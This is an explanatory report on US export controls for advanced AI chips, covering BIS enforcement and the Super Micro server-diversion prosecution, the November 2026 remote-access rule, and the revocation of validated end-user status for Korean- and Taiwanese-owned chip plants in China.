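Total BIS penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but such figures depend on a few large cases. Cadence, a chip-design software company, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, for sales to Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

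Several former officials blame political leaders more than understaffing. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), four people familiar with the enforcement unit say that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. They say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler regularly obstructed inquiries into suspected foreign sellers, and that frustrated investigators took cases to the FBI. The sources are anonymous and may have their own grievances, and the same department did bring the Super Micro case. The department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees AI chips on 20 November 2026.

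The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department had assigned BIS agents to guard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The department confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Losing four agents would reduce the force by about 2%, so the departure of up to 50 experienced employees in 18 months, which former officials described to CBS, probably did more damage.

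### The Super Micro case and other prosecutions

The largest American prosecution is *United States v. Liaw*, in federal court in Manhattan. In an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each faced one count of conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

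Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and brokers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which official summaries often treat as the amount diverted. The indictment gives a value only for servers sent to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. It also says that the company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying and that most of the servers went to China, so the total diverted is probably well above $510 million.

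The indictment also describes how the group got past inspections. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun lied to the Commerce Department officer who came to inspect, by which time the real servers were in China.

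Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three conspiracies and to obstructing justice. A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026 but has reportedly moved to March 2027, a date found only in Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

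The other cases are much smaller:

- **Operation Gatekeeper.** The Justice Department announced this investigation on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, as The Wire China (2026) noted. A Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty. Epoch AI's reading of the plea agreement is that 1,776 of its chips reached China.
- **The 750-server case.** In late March 2026 the authorities arrested two Americans and a Hong Kong citizen over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they are accused of signing false statements that the servers were not going to China.
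- **ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor.** By Epoch AI's count, these two cases from 2025 involved about 1,600 H100s and 400 older A100s.

Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began in October 2023, almost four years before Sun's sentencing. In that time Nvidia has moved from Hopper chips to Blackwell and then Rubin. So even when a prosecution succeeds, the buyers have already had the chips for most of the period when they were most valuable.

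The Commerce Department can also be slow to add companies to the Entity List. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS did not list the company until 17 months later, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department and three other agencies had supported the listing. Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers during those months.

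### The gain from one server

Whether a fine deters a smuggler depends on its size and on the chance of having to pay it. The following calculation uses one server with eight AI chips and rests on these assumptions:

- The server costs $250,000, close to the $227,000 average in the 750-server case.
- A dealer in China pays 1.5 times that price, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the smuggler has no other costs.
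- The fine is twice the value of the sale, the maximum that Applied Materials paid.
- The authorities detect 25% of diversions, as in Epoch AI's middle case, and collect the full fine in one detected case out of five. The second figure is a guess, and probably a generous one.

The smuggler gains $125,000. The chance of paying is 25% × 20% = 5%, so the expected fine is:

5% × $500,000 = $25,000

The gain is five times the expected fine. For the expected fine to equal the gain, the authorities would have to collect the full fine in every case they detected. Even that would not be enough if the server sold for twice its price.

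The result is different for a server manufacturer. If it earns 10% on a $250,000 sale, its profit is $25,000, the same as the expected fine, and it also risks losing its supply from Nvidia or its right to export. Fines can therefore make manufacturers careful while hardly affecting the brokers who buy from them. Prison deters individuals more strongly, but only those the United States can arrest. The calculation also leaves out seizures, in which the smuggler would lose the whole server.

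### More agents

BIS has asked for $301 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, an increase of $179 million. The money would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, and the request includes 290 more agents. The request was still before Congress in late November 2026. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million for the whole agency, and Congress gave it $235 million.

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, Roll Call (2026) reported. The current average supports his claim, since fewer than 200 agents brought in $324 million in penalties, or more than $1.6 million each. At that rate, 290 more agents would bring in over $470 million a year. But the average depends on a few very large settlements, and there may not be enough companies like Cadence to sustain it. Overseas smugglers with no American assets would pay little.

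Money alone may not fix the problems auditors have found. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. New investigators would also make little difference if political appointees were blocking cases. Still, BIS has 45 cases and leads for each agent, so it could hardly follow up much more evidence with its current staff.

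### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information brings in. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the bill would also create a secure website for reports, protect informants from retaliation and fund the programme from fines. The House version covers foreigners, but only if the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. With the maximum fine of twice the value of the sale, a case would need to involve more than two $250,000 servers to qualify.

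The Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 on 22 April. Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site, lists no House action since. The bill is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

The law that funds BIS for 2026 already allows it to pay informants. The bill would make the reward predictable, which matters to someone deciding whether to risk a career. An informant inside the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case could have told investigators that the warehouse was full of dummies, which an inspector missed on a visit.

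The reward depends on BIS collecting a fine, so a warehouse worker who reports a large American company could become rich, while one who reports a broker in Shenzhen would probably get nothing. The bill also excludes known criminals. Depending on how officials interpret that exclusion, it could rule out people with the best evidence, because they have often taken part in the diversion. More reports would also mean more work for agents who already have too many leads.

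### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted. The department could choose among inspections, statements from the buyer and signals from the chip.

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because data takes time to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An answer from Shanghai, over 3,500 kilometres away, would take at least 35 milliseconds. Smugglers can't speed up the answer, so to cheat they would have to copy the chip's secret identification key to a machine in Malaysia or stop the chip from answering. A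 missing answer doesn't prove that a chip has moved, but it gives investigators a reason to check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called chip-tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software that an operator installs may be easier to defeat than a check built into the chip.

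Other critics worry about lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that strict American rules on satellites in 1998 led foreign manufacturers to advertise models without American parts. He fears that the chip bills will push customers towards Huawei in the same way. The comparison fits rules that delay or forbid sales better than a location check, which an honest buyer would pass. Some foreign governments may still dislike having American tracking in their data centres.

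Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Rehman notes that the version a House committee passed in March accepts "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, and gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support the criticism of periodic inspections, since a smuggler who knows when an inspector is coming can prepare.

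According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law. Its effect will depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department requires signals from the chips or accepts inspections and paperwork. Signals would let BIS monitor hundreds of thousands of chips without visiting them, but they would not help with stolen or smuggled memory, because a loose HBM stack has no processor to send them.

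## What did the November 2026 rule change?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced AI chip could usually rent one abroad. It might pay a cloud company in Malaysia for time on servers there, send code and data over the internet, and download the results, which could include a fully trained model, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. Loizos reports in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that foreign data centres of this kind supply about 24% of China's AI computing power.

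BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts these rentals. It also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, tightens the checks on foundries (companies that make chips to other companies' designs) and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

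BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called BIS's effort to distance itself from the rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. BIS still has to explain the rule, decide licence applications and investigate breaches, so its lack of enthusiasm could affect how well the rule works.

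### The 12 million limit

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to some data centres outside the United States. An exporter needs the licence if it knows that a centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Most are Chinese.

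Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The number of H100s at the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A centre can therefore rent 757 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 758. National Law Review (2026) gives approximate figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
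|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low. Servers holding 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. By May 2026 BIS had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to companies in China itself.

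An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres" that share work over a network. The limit seems to apply separately to operators with no such links. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated clouds, which would be enough for many experiments and for serving users. If it pooled them to train one large model, the centres might count as linked.

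BIS is more lenient towards a Malaysian company that rents chips to Chinese customers than towards a Chinese company that wants its own data centre in Malaysia. It reviews licence applications case by case for the Malaysian company, but applies a presumption of denial to the Chinese one.

The control also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same 758 H100s in Virginia.

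The other main exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The customer must use the computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could probably use the exclusion for its video feed but not for a chatbot. But the same chips can run both, and a report filed at the time of sale will not show how they are used a year later.

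### The customer's customers

Companies that sell chips and servers must now find out who rents them. If Dell sells servers to a data centre in Thailand, BIS expects Dell to obtain the centre's checks on its customers and be able to produce them on request. The checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the centre refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that Dell knows of a prohibited use, unless Dell resolves the doubt before shipping.

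The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Ownership matters because a Chinese group could otherwise spin off a company in Singapore and rent through it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS now interprets "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership.

The duty can extend one step further. A data centre might rent chips to a genuinely Singaporean start-up that trains a model for a Chinese company. BIS counts this as computing power provided "for" the Chinese company, so the server maker may need to know about the start-up's contract, which is two steps removed from the server sale.

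These checks could expose an operator that openly serves Chinese customers, but they are much weaker against one that lies. The seller depends on the operator's files, and an inspector who counts the servers can't see who is using them. Investigators would need billing records or network logs to find out.

The control still applies after delivery. If an operator starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Sellers must warn buyers of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned data centres abroad get no exemption.

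Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline risks losing access to new American hardware.

### Were the rentals already illegal?

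BIS says many of these rentals had always needed a licence. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies to chips exported "for an entity" that is Chinese-owned. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says this always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese-owned company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS adds that companies that breached the requirement should report themselves.

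This older requirement, as BIS interprets it, covers different data centres from the new one. A centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company is over 50% but far below 12 million TPP. A centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company is well under 50%, but the rented chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the 12 million threshold.

The industry had good reasons to think that renting was allowed. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation, which Congress has not passed. In May 2026, when BIS confirmed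 that the 2023 requirement was still in force, Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* described that requirement as a rule about companies that receive chips. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing.

BIS can point out that its older opinions dealt with providing computing power as a service, while the 2023 rule covers shipping hardware. A server maker that supplies a Singaporean cloud company with a cluster built for ByteDance is arguably exporting it "for" ByteDance. But a company could hardly have guessed the 50% test from that wording.

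Companies still cannot safely ignore BIS's interpretation. Applied Materials was fined even though it had misunderstood the rules. But a company that reports itself may be admitting to an offence that a court would not recognise.

BIS's authority over future rentals is also open to challenge. Its legal basis is strong when it restricts a new shipment because of what the buyer will do with it, as many export controls do. The basis is weaker when an operator that already owns the chips takes on a new customer. BIS can point out that the EAR already treat a change of end use or end user as a transfer. An operator could reply that BIS is regulating a service, which BIS long said the EAR did not cover.

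### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries pose an unusually high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips and has no 12 million TPP threshold.

The lack of a threshold matters because smugglers often move small quantities. The GB300 rack that Gigabyte sent to Malaysia has a TPP of less than 4 million. The data-centre control would not have covered a shipment of that size, but Gigabyte would have had to apply for an American licence under the new country requirement. BIS could then have examined the customer or arranged a visit before the rack left Taiwan. The diversion might still have happened, since the Malaysian buyer may have looked respectable.

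BIS reviews these applications case by case. Another National Law Review (2026) article says BIS also considers how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American investigators. An honest Malaysian buyer's chance of approval therefore depends partly on its government. BIS threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

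The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. India, which appears in the C4ADS records as a route to Hong Kong, is not one of the five.

Exporters need no licence under this part of the rule if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, subject to the limit on Chinese customers. A Chinese-owned company based in California also seems to fit the wording, but the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers would still apply to it.

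In return, the exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users. It must also give each product's name and stock code, control-list entry, TPP, quantity and transaction date. BIS could compare the quantities with import records or a data centre's declared capacity. However, National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers, which Bloomberg used to connect the Shanghai rack to Gigabyte.

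### The TSMC die in Huawei's processor

The third part of the rule deals with how a restricted company can get its chips without smuggling or renting them, by having another firm order them from a foreign foundry.

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

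A foundry can examine a design and check the name on the order, but it may not know who will eventually use the chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the burden of proof on the foundry. The presumption in its due-diligence rule, that a chip is a restricted AI chip, applies to logic chips made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology. Foundries and OSATs could overcome it in three ways:

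- The designer has BIS approval, or counts as "authorised" because it comes from a trusted country and meets certain conditions.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
- An OSAT that BIS has approved packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The November rule removes the two attestation routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, certain countries, including China, other countries in several US control groups, and the five that now need licences. A front company in Singapore can no longer get its chip cleared on the transistor count alone. It has to be an approved or authorised designer, which gives BIS a chance to examine its owners and customers.

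Presuming that a chip is restricted makes little difference if the foundry can ship it to its destination without a licence. BIS closed this gap by requiring foundries and OSATs to get a licence to send a restricted AI chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. As written, the rule addresses much of Chris McGuire's earlier warning about Chinese shell companies, though it doesn't show how closely BIS will check the foundries.

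The burden falls partly on companies with no connection to China. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries can count as authorised, and Israel belongs to neither group. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers without existing BIS approval. Foundries and packagers elsewhere, including in South Korea, must also screen their design customers again.

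A front company in Taiwan or Germany could still use the attestation routes, so the rule makes the Sophgo route harder mainly for designers from countries BIS already distrusts.

### Loose memory and decoy chips

The data-centre control covers every part of entry 3A090 except paragraph c, which covers HBM. An HBM stack cannot compute anything on its own, so counting it towards a data centre's total processing performance would make little sense. The 2024 licence requirement for sending HBM to China remains in place.

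The new country requirement does not seem to cover memory shipped on its own either, since WilmerHale describes it as applying to chips and the servers that contain them. SK Hynix can still send HBM to a Malaysian-owned packaging company without a destination-based licence, although an Nvidia server sent to the same town would need one.

BIS also appears to have left the exclusion for co-packaged chips unchanged. Neither its summary of the rule nor Holland & Knight's list of the main changes mentions the "dominant function" condition.

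The foundry changes might stop some of these decoys by accident. If the designer is based in Hong Kong or Singapore and the processor is made with recent technology, the foundry can no longer clear it by attesting to a low transistor count. A foundry could still do this for a designer in South Korea or Taiwan. A decoy can also be made with older technology, which the presumption does not cover, because it only has to look plausible.

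### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the main exceptions to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Companies could have shipped freely to 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Many other countries could have received chips up to a national cap, and small orders would have needed no licence. The rule would also have controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

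BIS never enforced the rule, but its text stayed in the EAR until November 2026. The new rule removes the country tiers, the control on model parameters and the exceptions that went with them. It also removes a special authorisation for trusted data centres.

The small-order exception let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new limit instead covers how much computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies, so a German cloud company with no Chinese customers can now import any number of chips without a licence. WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low" because it is less than half the old allowance, but the two numbers measure different things.

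BIS kept two parts of the old framework. One is an exception that lets companies send chips abroad to be built into servers. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a chip stays under US control after a foreign company puts it into a server. BIS needs that reach to control servers such as those Gigabyte assembles in Taiwan.

### Nvidia stops shipments

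Within about a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report, says that Dell and Super Micro told buyers about the halt. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Financial Times's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* cites a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia tightens its checks on partners in the region.

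The halt goes further than the rule, which still lets American-owned data centres in these countries receive chips without a country licence and lets other buyers apply for one. But Nvidia would take a considerable risk by shipping before it knew what evidence BIS would accept about a buyer's customers.

A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out, and that this was causing "sheer chaos in the region". By 5 December BIS had posted answers to common questions and instructions for the monthly reports on its website. Part of the confusion may come from misunderstanding the deadline, which applies to centres that have restricted users and want to keep them. The Financial Times describes it as a demand that cloud companies prove they have no such users.

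Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, but some bankers have already stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may withdraw. Lenders could end up enforcing much of the rule, because data centres that depend on Chinese tenants are now risky investments even if BIS might eventually license them.

To show Southeast Asia's importance to Nvidia, the Financial Times cites the $104 billion of revenue the company booked through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. That figure overstates sales to the region because it includes some revenue from Taiwan and China.

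Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to move towards Huawei's chips more quickly as they lose access to Nvidia servers abroad. But Huawei cannot immediately make more chips to meet the extra demand, because it is short of HBM. In the meantime, Chinese developers who lose their rented servers will have more reason to buy smuggled ones.

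## How do foreign-owned chip plants in China obtain American equipment?

Some of the most advanced chip plants in China belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Washington lets these plants buy American machines that it withholds from Chinese competitors making similar chips. The main ones are:

| Plant | Owner | Products | Approximate share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | Flash memory (NAND), which keeps data when the power is off | 40% of its flash |
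| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | Flash memory | 20% of its flash |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips, such as those in cars | 3% of its capacity |

The shares for the three memory plants are press estimates from 2023 and may have changed since. Samsung then supplied about a third of the world's flash memory and SK Hynix nearly a third of the world's DRAM, so Xi'an made very roughly an eighth of the world's flash and Wuxi very roughly an eighth of its DRAM. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share offering, lists the company's plants but doesn't give the output of each. Two of its five DRAM plants are in Wuxi, and its Dalian site is one of four that make flash. Nearly a quarter of the company's employees work in China.

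Nanjing matters much less to TSMC. The 3% figure comes from Taiwan's economics ministry, according to TrendForce, which also cites a press report that the plant makes about 60,000 wafers a month. That would be about 4% of the 17 million wafers TSMC can make in a year. Two-thirds of the plant's wafers are for older 28- and 22-nanometre chips, which sell for less. The plant brought in about 2.4% of TSMC's 2024 revenue, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder.

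BIS classes flash memory as advanced if it has 128 or more layers, and logic chips if they are made at 16 nanometres or smaller. All four plants make at least some advanced chips, so shipping even fairly ordinary American equipment to them requires permission.

### How officials decide an application

The company that ships the goods normally applies for the licence. If Lam Research sells machines to Samsung's plant in Xi'an, Lam tells BIS what the machines are, how many it is sending, what they cost and who will use them. A foreign company that re-exports a controlled machine has to apply in the same way.

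Under a 1995 executive order, BIS passes the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. The order allows 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president, not counting time BIS spends waiting for more information.

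In practice, applications can take much longer. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites an August survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in which many member companies reported long delays. Of those companies, 82% said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could fill the delayed order. The survey is weak evidence about chip tools because the group's members want faster licensing and the survey covered many kinds of goods.

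How the US reviews a license application depends on the item and the buyer. The October 2022 controls provided for case-by-case review of applications for foreign-owned plants. Reviewers consider the plant's level of technology, its customers and its compliance plans.

An approved licence covers a stated quantity of goods for a named user. It usually lasts four years, and BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on moving the goods to another site or a requirement to report their installation.

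### One etching machine, three buyers

Access to American equipment can depend more on the buyer than on the machine. Suppose Lam sells three identical etching machines that are not among the most sensitive tools, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) placed under entries 3B001 and 3B002.

Samsung's Xi'an plant makes advanced flash memory, so Lam Research needs permission to send an etcher there. Until the end of 2025, the plant's validated end-user (VEU) status let Lam ship it without applying for a licence. In 2026, Samsung's annual licence has to cover the etcher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is likely to allow it as a replacement for a worn-out machine but not as part of a new production line.

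A Chinese plant that makes only older chips can usually buy the etcher without a licence, so the sale involves less paperwork than one to Samsung's plant. Lam must still check for BIS's red flags, such as a link to advanced production. A more sensitive tool, such as one that etches the deep holes in HBM, would be harder to sell to the Chinese plant than to Samsung's. Lam would need a licence for either sale, and BIS would presume denial for the Chinese plant.

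SMIC is on the Entity List, so Lam needs a licence even if the etcher is for one of SMIC's older production lines. When BIS listed SMIC, it said it would presume denial of licences for equipment uniquely required to make chips of 10 nanometres or below and review all other applications case by case. An application to sell SMIC an ordinary etcher therefore had some chance of approval, but the seller might wait a long time for an answer, as Applied Materials did.

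### From a one-year permission to VEU status

BIS created the VEU programme in 2007 for factories in countries where exports would otherwise need separate licences. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments examined each factory and decided what it could receive. Suppliers could then ship those goods without applying for a licence each time.

The factory accepted conditions in return. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), the factory could use the goods only for civilian purposes and needed the US government to approve its customers in advance. It also had to protect the technology, submit plans for its future development, keep records and report to the bureau.

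SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi entered the VEU programme in 2010 and Samsung's in Xi'an in 2013. The controls of October 2022 restricted equipment for advanced plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, and VEU status did not exempt a plant from them. That month BIS gave SK Hynix separate permission to keep supplying its Chinese plants for one year. It gave Samsung and TSMC similar permissions.

A year later BIS solved the problem for the two Korean companies by expanding their VEU status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) let Samsung receive everything subject to the EAR that it needed to develop or make flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix received the same permission for DRAM in Wuxi. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, along with its specially designed parts, software and technology.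 The rule also exempted the two plants from restrictions on Americans helping to make advanced chips in China.

SK Hynix's prospectus dates the company's VEU designation to October 2023, but the rule shows that its Wuxi plant already had that status and that BIS was broadening it. The Biden administration therefore greatly enlarged an existing permission, which matters for later arguments about the programme.

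The Dalian plant was on the VEU list separately, as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy it with the rest of Intel's flash business, and paid $6.6 billion in 2021 and $2.2 billion in 2025. The plant was still listed under Intel's name when BIS removed it.

TSMC also obtained VEU status for its Nanjing plant, with no expiry date. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* called it "a permanent authorization" but warned that the United States might still end it.

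### Why Commerce revoked it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that it would remove the three Korean-owned plants from the validated end-user (VEU) list. It published the notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), on 2 September, to take effect on 31 December, which gave the companies and their suppliers 120 days to obtain licences. The notice did not name TSMC, but TSMC's Nanjing plant also lost its VEU status on 31 December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

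In the notice, BIS estimated that the change would lead to another 1,000 licence applications a year, or about four every working day. It allowed 29.7 minutes for each:

1,000 × 29.7 minutes = 495 hours

The estimate covers only the time needed to fill in the forms, not the months an application might spend under review or the cost of halting production if a part did not arrive. It also seems to assume that suppliers would go back to applying separately, which the annual licences later made largely unnecessary.

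The notice attributes the decision to the interagency committee but doesn't explain the decision. Commerce gave its reasons in a press release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) said VEU status had let a few foreign companies bring American equipment into China without licences, a privilege that no American-owned plant had. Kessler said the administration wanted to close loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage.

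"Loophole" is a poor description of a programme that four departments had deliberately run for 18 years. The fairness argument has some merit because Samsung and SK Hynix compete with the American memory maker Micron, but Micron makes no memory wafers in China, so it had no similar plant there that needed the privilege. The change could also reduce American toolmakers' sales to the Korean companies.

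Commerce's stronger reason was that it planned to stop the plants from growing. It said it would license equipment to keep existing plants running, but did not intend to let them add capacity or upgrade their technology. The broad 2023 permission had given the owners considerable freedom to expand advanced memory production in China. A larger plant there trains more Chinese engineers and gives more business to local suppliers, even if its owner is a close American partner. Beijing might also take control of the plant in a crisis.

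Two years earlier, BIS had thought cooperation with South Korea was worth those risks. Alan Estevez, then its under secretary, described the VEU programme as a way to achieve American security aims while keeping memory supply chains secure. The two governments had negotiated over the 2023 permission, so Seoul had reason to see the revocation as a change to what they had agreed, as well as a problem for two companies.

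Soon after the announcement, Jie (2025) reported in The Korea Herald article *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* that the companies and the South Korean government feared licensing delays would disrupt production. Chip plants run day and night, and a machine waiting for one controlled part can hold up wafers at every later step. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) also objected, accusing the US government of acting selfishly and using export controls as a tool.

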